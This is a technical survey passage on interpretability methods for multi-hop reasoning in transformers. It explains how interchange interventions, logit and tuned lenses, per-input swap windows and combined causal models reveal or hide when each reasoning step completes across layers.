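In this network, differences in timing account for the entire 19% shortfall when accuracy at layer 2 is 81%. An analyst may mistake that shortfall for noise and conclude that the network roughly follows the algorithm. Reaching 90% at one layer requires about 95% of the inputs to share the same timing, because each swap involves two inputs and both must be at the right stage.

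More generally, if h(l) is the share of inputs that hold s1 after layer l, then

IIA(l) = h(l)²

under the same assumptions. Differences in timing do no harm if the periods overlap. Suppose group A kept s1 for one layer longer and produced its answer at layer 5. Both groups would then hold s1 after layer 4, and that layer would score 100%. The fixed alignment fails only when there is no layer that suits every input.

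Other kinds of network can produce the same best score. Suppose the network answers the questions in group B by association, without going through s1. Layers 2 and 3 would still score 25%, but layers 4 and 5 would drop to 0%. An analyst who reports only the best layer cannot tell this network from one that follows the algorithm on every input. Reporting the scores for all layers would at least distinguish these two cases.

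The choice of test questions can also hide the problem. If the questions all came from group A, layer 2 would score 100%, and the analyst might claim that the network always completes the first lookup by layer 2. Geiger and colleagues raise the more general concern that a variable may exist only on the narrow set of inputs researchers used to find it.

### When mistimed swaps succeed

The 25% ceiling depends on every mistimed swap failing. One reason to doubt this is that s1 may stay in the residual stream after the network has used it. Suppose the slot in the example is never emptied. A source from group A then still holds Steven Spielberg after layer 4, and a base from group B can use that value. At layers 4 and 5, every pair with a base from group B succeeds, whatever the source, so the score rises from (1 − p)² to 1 − p. With equal groups, the best layer scores 50% instead of 25%. The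 worst case is a group A share of about 62%, at which no layer scores above 38%.

The source input only has to contain s1 in readable form, but the base input must not have used its own s1 yet and must not be about to overwrite the swapped value. So finding a value at a layer in every input would not be enough to justify aligning the variable with that layer.

A mistimed swap can also succeed because the analyst's map is too flexible. The example fixes the slots in advance, but in practice the analyst has to find them. After layer 2, the network has not yet produced John Lennon for a question from group B, but the stream contains "Imagine" and "performer", from which a sufficiently complicated reading function could work out his name. The usual procedure encourages this. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the analyst runs an input through both the network and the algorithm, then pairs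 the vector in the cell with the variable's value in the algorithm. The pairing fails only if two inputs produce the same vector but need different values. This should rarely happen in transformers, since Sutter and colleagues assume, based on earlier results, that different inputs lead to different hidden states. A reading function for s1 therefore exists after layer 2 even for group B, and only a swap can show that the network has not done the lookup.

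Swaps also stop being a reliable check if the analyst may redefine the network's variables using any map that loses no information. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Denis Sutter and others, which shows that with unrestricted maps, a network implements every suitable algorithm. The network must solve the task, be large enough for the algorithm to fit, and have layers that roughly preserve information. The theorem allows maps of any complexity, whereas much of the research on language models uses only linear ones.

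The newer work by Sutter and colleagues is closer to practice because it concerns linear maps. They imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it affects nothing. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can pick out a direction at 45 degrees between the two, and a swap along it makes the verb change with the subject's gender, even though the model itself never connects them. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

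The same thing could happen with timing. After layer 4, the network no longer uses s1 for a question from group A, but the stream may still contain a trace of the director's name and a direction that steers the output towards another person. If a learned map connects the two, the swap succeeds even though the network has finished using s1. Sutter and colleagues did not test this case, but their results mean that a high score at one layer does not establish that all inputs are at the same stage there, just as a low score does not establish that the network uses a different algorithm.

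### Aligning s1 with every layer at once

An obvious way around the problem is to give s1 a larger cell, made up of its slot after all six layers. The reading function returns whatever name it finds in any of them. On the question about Imagine, the contents of the cell depend on the group:

- Group A: empty, Lennon, Lennon, empty, empty, empty
- Group B: empty, empty, empty, Lennon, Lennon, empty

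The reading function returns "John Lennon" for both, and the partition is still the same for every input.

Geiger and colleagues do something similar with bubble sort, an algorithm that repeatedly passes through a list and swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order. Some lists need more passes than others. Geiger and colleagues' causal model has a separate row of variables for each pass. They merge all later versions of each list position into one variable, which holds that position's history, and then use value merge to keep only the value the history settles on. The final model maps unsorted lists to sorted ones and contains no passes, so it applies regardless of how many passes a list needs.

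This leaves many interventions without a counterpart in the algorithm. Only interventions on whole cells have a translation, so a swap at any single layer, such as one after layer 2 alone, no longer has one. Beckers and Halpern describe the same difficulty in an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the simpler model keeps only each group's total vote. If someone makes one voter vote yes, that group's total can still be anything from 1 to 33. Because the intervention does not set the total to a particular value, Beckers and Halpern leave its translation undefined. Setting the votes of all 33 members does have a translation.

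For the lookup network, the corresponding intervention overwrites the s1 slot after each of the six layers with the contents recorded on the source. This works if base and source belong to the same group, since the name is then in the slot when the base reads it. It fails for mixed pairs because a base from group A reads its slot after layer 3, when the slot of a source from group B is empty, and a base from group B reads its slot after layer 5, when the slot of a source from group A has already been emptied. The score is p² + (1 − p)², or 50% with equal groups. This is better than 25%, but constructive abstraction requires agreement on every pair. The failure comes from the value merge, which treats the two histories as the same value although they have different effects. Beckers and Halpern warn against this.

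The analyst could instead write "Steven Spielberg" into the slot after every layer, regardless of when the source run held him. In the constructed network, this always produces "Kate Capshaw". But no input fills the slot after all six layers, so this is not an interchange intervention with a recorded history, and the reading function built from real runs is undefined for it. The analyst would have to extend the function to states the network never reaches without intervention. A further difficulty in a trained transformer is that different layers may encode the same person differently.

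Even if this worked perfectly, it would show only that the answer depends on s1 and that the network represents s1 somewhere in its six layers, which is a much weaker claim than the original. The claim would be equally true of a network that finished every first lookup at layer 1 and then waited, so it would not identify the layer at which the first lookup is complete. It also would not explain how s1 gets from one layer to the next. Beckers and Halpern compare a model in which X2 copies X1 with one in which the two are unrelated. If the only permitted intervention on the unrelated pair sets both to the same value, each model counts as an abstraction of the other under an earlier, looser definition of abstraction. Writing the same name into every layer has a similar limitation, because it gives the same result whether layer 3 inherits the name from layer 2 or looks it up again.

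## Measuring the layer at which each step completes

To match swaps to each input's timing, an analyst first has to find that timing. For a single input and a value such as the bridge entity s1, they can measure the following, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

- The first readable layer is the earliest layer at which a decoder recovers the value.
- The swap window is the set of layers at which replacing the value changes the output as the algorithm predicts.
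- The last effective layer is the end of the swap window. After it, the network has used the value, so replacing it no longer changes the output.

In the hypothetical six-layer network, s1 is first readable after layer 2 for a question from group A. Its swap window is layers 2 and 3, so its last effective layer is 3. If the network never emptied the slot, s1 would stay readable up to layer 6, but the swap window would not change.

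### Reading a value out of a layer

Researchers decode a layer's vector with probes or with Patchscopes, which inserts the vector into a second prompt. Two other decoders use the model's own output step. The logit lens applies that step directly to an earlier layer's vector, as if the remaining layers added nothing, so it needs no training. The tuned lens first passes the vector through a map trained for that layer, then applies the output step.

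The first readable layer can depend heavily on the decoder. Biran and colleagues could often decode the bridge entity from the early layers of LLaMA 2 13B with Patchscopes. From later layers, nearly all their successes came from inserting the vector after the final layer, which is roughly what the logit lens does. With the logit lens alone, they would therefore have placed the first lookup much later.

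The layer at which a step completes also depends on the token position where it is measured, so the layer means little unless the analyst reports the token. In the same 40-layer model, on questions it answered correctly, the bridge entity on average first became readable at layer 7.7 at the last token of the first hop ("Imagine") and at layer 18.2 at the last token of the prompt.

A decoder that gets many attempts will tend to succeed at an earlier layer. Biran and colleagues inserted each vector into every layer of the second prompt, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a success if any of them named the entity, which amounts to about 96 attempts per vector in a 32-layer model. Even so, they recovered the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in only 41% to 78% of questions, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly. Failing to decode a value is therefore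 weak evidence that it is absent.

The threshold for "readable" also affects the result. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, trained networks that run an 11-layer block up to eight times on biographies of invented people. They measured how much a tuned lens could recover at each loop t in bits:

M(t) = H0 − CE(t)

Here H0 is the uncertainty about an attribute before reading anything (7.64 bits for 200 equally likely cities), and CE(t) is the lens's average prediction loss. With 100,000 people and eight loops, M reached half of its final value after about 4.9 loops and 95% after about 6.7. The lenses did worse than uniform guessing on people the network had never encountered, so it is unlikely that the lenses themselves were supplying the facts.

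### Readable values that the network does not use

A network may compute a value without using it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang et al., 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a study in which LLaMA 2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply it to the second hop. In those cases, a probe would show the first step as complete even though the answer did not depend on it.

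A value can also stay readable long after the network has used it. Massoli and colleagues probed two looped models that answer chains of up to a dozen hops. Earlier entities stayed readable after later ones appeared in the model trained with a fixed number of loops, but faded in the model trained with a varying number. The last layer at which a value is readable is therefore weak evidence of when the network finished using it.

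A model may not output the final answer even when that answer is readable at an intermediate layer. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, applied the logit lens to Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, as it processed stories with ten family relations. The correct answer was the top prediction in up to 50% of stories at intermediate layers but in only 10% at the final layer. They think part of the drop comes from the prompt's format, which differs from the one the model was trained on.

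### Finding the swap window

To find the swap window for one question b, the analyst keeps b as the base, draws many sources, and repeats the swap at every layer:

W(b, l) = share of sources s for which N(b, s, l) = A(b, s)

N and A are the same outputs as in the formula for IIA, except that the network's swap is now made at layer l. The swap window of b contains the layers where W(b, l) is high, for example at least 0.9. If every base uses the same sources, IIA at layer l is the average of W(b, l) over all bases. The analyst should use only sources in which the value is already readable at that layer, to exclude those that have not finished their own lookup.

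The window can open before the step is complete. In the question about Jaws, attention may copy "director" to the "Jaws" token before the network has identified Steven Spielberg. If the analyst swaps the whole vector at that point, the later layers may finish the lookup in the base run and still produce "Kate Capshaw". The successful swap shows that the vector contains enough information to determine s1, but the network may not have computed s1 yet.

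Massoli and colleagues reduced this problem by swapping only the directions that a probe had linked to entities. In one of the looped models, tested on ten-hop chains, swapping in a different entity at one token produced the predicted answer in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the loop. When the source had reached the same entity through a different relation, the model still gave the original answer in over 99.5% of cases at loops 2 to 5. This suggests that the swapped part represents the entity, not an unfinished lookup.

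The window in which a swap at "Imagine" works ends once attention has copied John Lennon to the last token. This may happen several layers before the spouse lookup, so the analyst has to follow the value from token to token. Biran and colleagues did this by blocking attention from the end of the first hop to the last token, seven layers at a time, and checking whether the answer changed.

Another approach is to look for the attention heads that carry the value. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) replaced the output of individual heads with its average over 450 correct prompts to find heads that mattered when the model had to infer the bridge entity but not when the prompt supplied it. The paper then used Patchscopes to check that the entity was readable in the head's layer, although one success in several trials was enough to pass.

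### What averages hide

A single reported layer cannot show whether a step completes at the same layer on every question. Suppose one network completes the first step at layer 4 on every question, and another completes it at layer 2 on half of them and at layer 6 on the rest. The average is layer 4 for both, but a fixed alignment at layer 4 suits only the first network. Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens on their 8-layer network and identified layer 5 as the transition between the two hops. That may be right for every question, but a curve of average probabilities would look similar if the transition happened at layer 4 on some questions and at layer 6 on others.

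Averages can also suggest a change that individual inputs do not confirm. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on arithmetic. Their summary measure indicated that the fine-tuned model computed in deeper layers. On single problems, however, the change mostly affected the last one or two tokens before the prediction, and the other tokens stopped mattering at about the same layer as before.

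### Recording step timing for each input

An analyst can check for this by keeping the measurements for each input. In the six-layer network, the records for three questions might look as follows. The network answers the third question by association.

| Question | s1 first readable | Swap window of s1 | Answer first readable | Step timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 2–3 | 4 | (2, 4) |
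| Group B | 4 | 4–5 | 6 | (4, 6) |
| By association | never | none | 3 | (none, 3) |

To produce such a record, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the token positions, the decoder and the thresholds on one set of questions, then measure on another.
2. For each question, store the decoder's result at every layer, and take as the first readable layer the start of a run of correct results, so that one lucky reading does not count.
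3. Swap at every layer, using enough sources to estimate W(b, l) for that question alone.
4. Record a step as complete at the first layer where the value is readable and the swap works. If the two measurements disagree, store both layers as a range.
5. Keep the questions on which a value never becomes readable or has no swap window, and report how many there are.

The last step matters because the network may be using a different method on such questions. Pan and colleagues describe work in which models formed a readable bridge entity when they reasoned through it, but not when they used a shortcut. Dropping these questions would make the algorithm appear to fit better than it does.

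Swaps take a lot of compute. With 100 base questions, 20 sources each and 32 layers, step 3 takes 64,000 runs for one variable at one token. Massoli and colleagues used only probes, which take less compute. After each loop, they measured how far along the chain every entity could be read correctly and with high confidence. The loop at which this point first reaches a given entity estimates when that step completed.

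### Small models trained on chains of facts

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on data about 500 invented people linked by 20 relations. The questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", had two to four hops. After training on two million four-hop questions, the models answered all 3,000 new ones correctly.

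Yao and colleagues intervened at the last token before the answer because probes recovered all the entities in the chain there. To measure when the network has finished using each entity, they chose a source for each question with a different person at one hop and the same people at the other hops. Suppose Jennifer's chain goes through Robert to William, and the source's goes through Emma to William. If the network still uses the first entity after the swap, it will continue from Emma and probably get the wrong answer. If it has already reached William, the swap makes no difference, because William is in both chains.

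Yao and colleagues reported the average drop in the probability of the correct answer over 3,000 questions. Replacing the first entity had its strongest effect in layer 1 and little effect in higher layers. Replacing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and replacing the third and fourth had an effect in later layers. A drop in probability shows that the answer depends on the entity, but not that the output changes to the one the algorithm predicts. Each replacement also copied the whole vector, so it may have carried information about the source's relations.

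These averages show the order of the hops but not when each hop occurs for any one question. The result for layers 2 and 3 would be the same whether every question needed the second entity in both layers or some needed it only in layer 2 and others only in layer 3.

To find out how much depth the task requires, they also trained shallower models on a smaller set of 250 people and 10 relations. The table gives the test accuracy.

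| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Accuracy first exceeded 90% with three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops. Yao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They also proved a lower bound on the number of layers L needed for k hops:

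L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where p is the number of bits of precision, d the width of the residual stream and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that attention does not depend on the starting entity, and it holds for some sets of relations but not all. For GPT-2 small with 32-bit numbers, d is 768 and H is 12, so the bound stays below one layer until k exceeds two million. It shows that depth must eventually grow with k in a model of fixed width, but it does not explain why four hops needed five layers.

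### Large pretrained models

Csordás and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the pretrained language models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. If a model solves a problem in steps, tokens needed for later steps should matter until later layers. To test this, they replaced the residual stream at one token after one layer with an average vector and measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all tokens, including those for later operations, mattered until about the middle of the network. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but the second half of the layers again had little effect.

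They then compared many questions using a depth score:

d = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l), summed over all layers l

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on the computation at later tokens. The score rises if later layers matter more. It stayed flat across the number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions about facts, and across the five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Each level had 20 examples. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, likewise found that the depth models use does not change with task difficulty.

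Curth and colleagues obtained partly different results with a more controlled task. Each story in the task describes a chain of family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer is a single token, and the difficulty depends only on the number of relations, which ranges from 2 to 10. They used 100 stories of each length and tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters.

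Under the logit lens, accuracy on short stories began to rise several layers earlier than accuracy on long ones in Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In most smaller models, it rose at the same layer for all lengths. Part of the delay on long stories might reflect lower final accuracy rather than later computation, since a curve that ends lower takes more layers to rise visibly. Comparing only stories that a model answers correctly would help separate the two.

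Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and then restored the original vector at one token and layer. They measured how far this brought back the original answer:

recovery = (g_restored − g_changed) / (g_original − g_changed)

where g is the gap between the model's scores for the original and the new answer, and negative results count as zero. When recovery at the changed word falls, later tokens have taken up its information. When recovery at the last token rises, the information has arrived there. In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also reached the last token earlier on average, but this second pattern did not appear when they repeated the test on stories with more varied relations. Each test used at most 30 stories, all of them cases where the change altered the model's prediction.

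They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they updated every weight, accuracy rose at later layers for longer stories, but the models lost their general language ability. When they used LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to selected weights (here the attention weights), all but the smaller Pythia models kept most of that ability, and the logit lens gave similar depths for stories of all lengths. In the recovery test, both kinds of fine-tuned model used more layers for longer stories.

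### Why the depth studies disagree

The disagreement mainly concerns pretrained models. Csordás and colleagues also trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on mathematics problems, and in the four examples they examined, later steps did use more depth. The results of Yao and colleagues agree with this, as do those from the fully fine-tuned models of Curth and colleagues. A model trained only on multi-step problems can devote all its layers to them, including those a general language model needs for other work, such as assembling words from tokens.

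The training objective can change when a step completes, even if the task and the final accuracy stay the same. When Massoli and colleagues trained looped networks only on the output of the last loop, facts became readable gradually, and later in networks that had more facts to store. When they trained on the output of every loop, with a separate readout for each, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop in all eight configurations they tested.

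MQuAKE questions depend on facts stored in the weights, so a model may know a shortcut or fail to recall a fact. The family stories supply every fact, and the model has to combine relations, which it can do in any order. For example, it can reduce "son's sister" to "daughter" before or after it considers the rest of the chain. The stories can show that longer chains use more layers, but not at which layer each step completes, because the steps have no fixed order. The difficulty levels in MATH are only a rough guide to the number of steps.

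The depth score also seems poorly suited to detecting a late lookup at the last token, because it measures how skipping a layer affects later tokens. If a model performs its second lookup at the end of the prompt and outputs the result immediately, much of that work affects only the current prediction, which the score leaves out. The score is also a weighted average, so equal effects in layers 3 and 5 would give the same score as a single effect in layer 4. Curth and colleagues raise a related objection to Hu and colleagues' study, which averaged its measurements over many answer tokens. So the flat scores are good evidence that harder problems do not shift computation toward later layers overall, but they do not show that each step completes at the same layer on every input.

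### Variation between inputs or only an average order

| Study | What it compares | What it shows about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Biran and colleagues | Individual two-hop questions | The first readable layer varies between questions |
| Yao and colleagues | Successive hops, averaged over questions | An average order |
| Csordás and colleagues | Groups of questions by hops or difficulty, and single examples | No increase in depth in pretrained models |
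| Curth and colleagues | Groups of stories by length | Average timing varies between groups in some models |
| Massoli and colleagues | Successive entities in ten-hop chains | An order of entities, with progress recorded for each chain |

Biran and colleagues give the most direct evidence that timing varies between inputs. They plotted how many questions first became readable at each layer, though some of that spread may come from the decoder, which relies on sampled text. Curth and colleagues show a difference between short and long stories, but not between two stories of the same length. None of these studies reports a separate swap window for each input, which would show more directly that a fixed alignment fails because of timing. An average order can also hide exceptions, such as the reversals Liu and colleagues found in longer chains.

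The results do not cover current frontier models. The largest model in these studies is Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, which Csordás and colleagues used to measure how much layers contribute and the effect of skipping them. They reported the comparisons by number of hops for smaller models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Biran and colleagues tested LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia models with up to 70 billion parameters. Decoding and swapping require access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers cannot repeat these measurements on models that companies offer only through an interface.

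## Grouping inputs by how far the computation has progressed

If the computation has progressed further for some inputs than for others at a given layer, the simplest remedy is to keep the layer fixed and describe each group of inputs separately. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) developed this approach in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* after finding that no single informative description fitted the middle layers of a small language model.

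### Addition at each layer of GPT-2 small

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, to complete prompts of the form "X+Y+Z=", where each number is between 1 and 10. The model learned to solve the task perfectly. At any layer it might have added nothing yet, added two of the numbers, or added all three. The researchers wrote a causal model for each possibility, each with a single intermediate variable P.

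| Description | P holds | The output is |
|---|---|---|
| X (likewise Y or Z) | X | P + Y + Z |
| X+Y (likewise Y+Z or X+Z) | X + Y | P + Z |
| Full sum | X + Y + Z | P |

Each description predicts a different result for the same swap. With base (4, 2, 8) and source (3, 9, 7), the X+Y description predicts 20, because 3 + 9 = 12 comes from the source and 8 comes from the base. The Z description predicts 4 + 2 + 7 = 13, because only the 7 comes from the source.

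For every description and layer, Pîslar and colleagues used DAS to look for P in a 256-dimensional subspace of the 4,608-dimensional residual stream across all six tokens. Subspaces of 64 and 128 dimensions gave similar results. Up to layer 4, DAS could find X, Y and Z separately. By layer 11, it could find only the full sum. Between these layers, the scores changed gradually, and the description with X+Y and Z fitted better than the other partial descriptions. A network that often adds X and Y first, leaving Z separate, would produce this pattern. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that this order arises because attention at Y can draw on X but not on Z.

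The full-sum description scored 100% at every layer, even where the numbers were still separate. If a subspace carries all three numbers, swapping in its value from the source input gives the source's answer whether or not the network has added them. Pîslar and colleagues call this description the trivial model because it always fits but doesn't show how the network computes the sum.

### Combining several causal models

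A combined causal model divides the inputs into groups and uses a different description for each. It contains the intermediate variables of all the descriptions, but an input activates only those of its own group. The others take a null value. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical network whose method depends on the size of X:

P_XY = x + y if x ≤ 3, otherwise null

P_YZ = y + z if 3 < x ≤ 6, otherwise null

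P_XYZ = x + y + z if x > 6, otherwise null

The output is the partial sum plus the remaining input. For (2, 5, 4), P_XY is 7 and the output is 7 + 4. For (5, 5, 4), P_YZ is 9 and the output is 5 + 9.

They define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs that it does not assign to the trivial model:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

In the example, 400 of the 1,000 inputs have x > 6, so the strength is 60%. IIA measures faithfulness. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. Assigning every input to X+Y gives full strength, but IIA falls wherever that description is wrong. The analyst therefore sets a minimum faithfulness and looks for the strongest combination that reaches it.

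Pîslar and colleagues score each description only on pairs within its own group, so swaps between groups don't count. If the base has x = 2 and the source has x = 5, for example, P_XY is null on the source, so there is no partial sum to copy. In the earlier six-layer network, where half the questions run two layers behind the rest, these mixed pairs make up half of all pairs. A combined model could therefore score 100% at layer 2 without being tested on any of them.

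### Assigning inputs to groups

To find the groups, Pîslar and colleagues build an evaluation graph for each description. Every input is a node, and each pair of inputs gets a weight of 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one and 0 if it works in neither. For a set of n inputs, IIA is the average weight:

IIA = 2 × (sum of weights) / (n(n − 1))

The assignment then proceeds as follows:

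1. For each description, sort the unassigned inputs by how well connected they are in its graph.
2. Add inputs in that order, leaving out any that would lower the group's IIA below the chosen threshold.
3. Keep the description with the largest group, remove that group's inputs, and repeat.
4. Assign any inputs that remain to the trivial model.

Their worked example has eight inputs, two descriptions and a threshold of 0.4. The better description has a total weight of 8 over 28 pairs, which gives an IIA of 0.29. The procedure selects inputs 1, 7, 4, 5 and 2, which have an IIA of 0.45 among themselves. The other description has no connections among inputs 3, 6 and 8, so the procedure assigns these to the trivial model. The combination explains five of the eight inputs, which is a strength of 62%.

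Because the procedure is greedy, it may miss a larger group. It also hides overlap, since it removes an input as soon as it matches one description, even if another fits equally well.

### Results for addition and Boolean logic

Pîslar and colleagues applied the procedure to the addition task at layer 7. At thresholds from 0.9 to 1, combinations such as Z with Y+Z covered more inputs than either description alone, and the combination of all descriptions covered the most. At 0.8, the advantage disappeared.

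They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate Boolean expressions of the form

OP1( OP2(X) B OP3(Y) )

where X and Y are true or false, B is "and" or "or", and each OP either negates its argument or leaves it unchanged. This gives 64 possible inputs. A network could work from the inside out, first computing X′ = OP2(X). Alternatively, it could apply the outer operator to each part first, using the rule that "not (not X and Y)" equals "X or not Y". In that case it would compute V = OP1(OP2(X)).

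At layer 10, single descriptions covered at most about half of the inputs with 100% faithfulness. Combining X or OP2 with X′ raised that share to 75%, and combining OP2 with V raised it to 88%. A natural interpretation of the combination of OP2 and X′ is that the layer still holds the operator on some inputs, while on others the network has already applied it.

However, a swap that has no effect on the network could produce some of these figures. X is true on 32 of the 64 inputs, and swapping X between any two of them should leave the output unchanged, so a swap that does nothing scores 100% on that half. X′ is true on 16 of the other 32 inputs, and a swap of X′ that does nothing scores 100% on those 16, which brings the total to 48 of 64, or 75%. The same calculation gives 75% for OP2 with X′ and for OP2 with V. Only the 88% result therefore exceeds what ineffective swaps could achieve if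 each description gets one group.

A swap of X that does nothing also agrees with the algorithm on about 75% of all pairs, so 0.8 is a low threshold for this task. The addition task is much less vulnerable because only 100 of its 1,000 inputs share any one value of Z, and no more than 100 share a value of X+Y. Ineffective swaps could therefore account for at most 10% of inputs per description. An analyst can avoid the problem on either task by scoring each group only on pairs for which the algorithm predicts a changed output.

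Another reason for caution is that many of the pairs in the evaluation graph were probably also training examples. Pîslar and colleagues trained the Boolean alignments on 4,096 swaps, the number of ordered pairs that 64 inputs allow.

### Separating well-explained from poorly explained inputs

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use a similar graph to find where a single description works. They first discard inputs that the model answers incorrectly. They connect two of the remaining inputs only if swaps work in both directions, and search for groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist. The search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn, repeatedly adds the input that keeps the group most densely connected, and returns the largest group found. Finally, they train a classifier to predict a new input's bucket, to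 check whether the division extends beyond the inputs used to find it.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 small learned to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3", where each variable records whether two tokens are equal or different. At layer 7, DAS found a direction at one token that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The method split the inputs by whether "o1 and o2" was true. For inputs where it is false, the answer equals o3, so a direction that tracks only o3 passes the test. They then repeated the analysis on "o1 and o2" and recovered the full structure of the algorithm, starting from the output alone.

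This result matters for timing because, for some inputs, the answer appeared to be complete at that token when the network held only o3 there. An input can therefore look further along than it is if a later variable happens to have the same value as an earlier one.

For the second task, Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who filled a given container. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer using the position of the relevant sentence. At layer 15, only 24% of input pairs were interchangeable. The well-explained bucket mainly contained questions about the first three sentences and the last. Yoav Gur-Arieh and others had already found by hand that the hypothesis works best at the two ends of the list.

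Li and colleagues sorted new questions by sentence position and found an IIA of 90% in the well-explained group. Sorting the questions with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features with only a few active at once, raised this to 98%. Ineffective swaps cannot explain these scores, because the group mixes questions about four different positions.

In the third task, Llama-3.1-8B had to name the language people speak in a given city. A learned subspace for language had an IIA of 14.3% overall. Li and colleagues found a bucket of English-speaking cities and a bucket of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a high score in that bucket is weak evidence that the subspace controls the language. Li and colleagues also conclude that the subspace does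 not represent language in general.

The buckets in these tasks reflect truth values, sentence positions and languages rather than stages of a computation. Li and colleagues note that they mostly tested hypotheses with one variable, and that large buckets may be harder to find when several variables interact.

### Reading progress from the groups

Pîslar and colleagues' groups do not measure progress directly either. Combining X+Y with Y+Z describes two different orders of addition, not two stages of the same one. Even when the descriptions are successive stages, several may fit the same input. For example, if the network has not yet added X and Y, a subspace that carries both numbers separately can still pass the X+Y test. The descriptions that fail are therefore as informative as those that succeed. An algorithm that adds X and Y first would have the following stages.

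| Descriptions that fit the input | Likely stage at this layer |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z and X+Y | Nothing added yet |
| Z and X+Y, but not X or Y | First addition complete |
| Only the full sum | Both additions complete, or stage unknown |

The last row shows a problem with using strength to measure timing. Inputs whose computation has finished are assigned to the trivial model, along with inputs that the analyst cannot explain. Strength may therefore fall in later layers only because the computation has finished on more inputs. The analyst can distinguish some finished inputs from unexplained ones by checking whether the answer is already readable at the last token.

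Testing every description on every group would also show whether the groups really differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the need for this with circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that recover most of a model's performance on a task. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt. The circuits differed with token frequency, but connections found for one frequency group also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

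In a separate task with small models trained to follow two different rules, the same tests did detect the difference. Groups with different descriptions may therefore reflect either different computations or arbitrary choices by the search procedure, and tests across groups can distinguish the two.

A combined model is also limited to describing one layer at a time. Pîslar and colleagues report groups for layer 7 on addition and layer 10 on Boolean logic. Repeating the procedure at layer 8 could place an input in the X group after layer 7 had placed it in the X+Y group, as if the network had undone the addition. The definition does not require an input's state at one layer to lead to its state at the next by a legal step of the algorithm.

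### Mixed timing or partial computation

Pîslar and colleagues conclude from the gradual curves that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. But the same curves could arise if the network built up X+Y gradually on every input. The middle layers would then hold a partly finished value for every input, and the inputs would not fall into groups at different stages.

Results for individual inputs can distinguish between these explanations. For each base input b and layer l, let W(b, l) again be the share of swaps that work, counting only swaps from sources that already hold the value. Suppose the average at layer 7 is 50%. With mixed timing, W is close to 100% for half of the inputs and close to 0% for the rest, so its variance across inputs is close to 0.25. If every input is half finished and each swap has an even chance of working, W is close to 50% for all of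 them. With 20 sources per input, chance alone would produce a variance of only 0.25 / 20 = 0.0125.

The next step is to follow each input through the layers. Psychologists have a method for this because they face the same problem with learning curves. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners who each jumped from chance to near-perfect accuracy. The average curve rose smoothly because the jumps came at different times. When they aligned the curves at each learner's jump, the average showed a sudden step. Data from people learning to sort images by a rule showed a similar step, from about 56% to 97% correct in one experiment.

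For a network, the analyst would align the curves at the layer where W(b, l) first passes a threshold and stays above it. This can exaggerate the step, because the rule for choosing the layer excludes high scores just before it and low scores just after it. Smith and Ell found by simulation that the effect was negligible in their data, where accuracy differed greatly before and after the jump. The analyst can avoid this exaggeration by using half of the sources to locate the transition and the other half to draw the curve.

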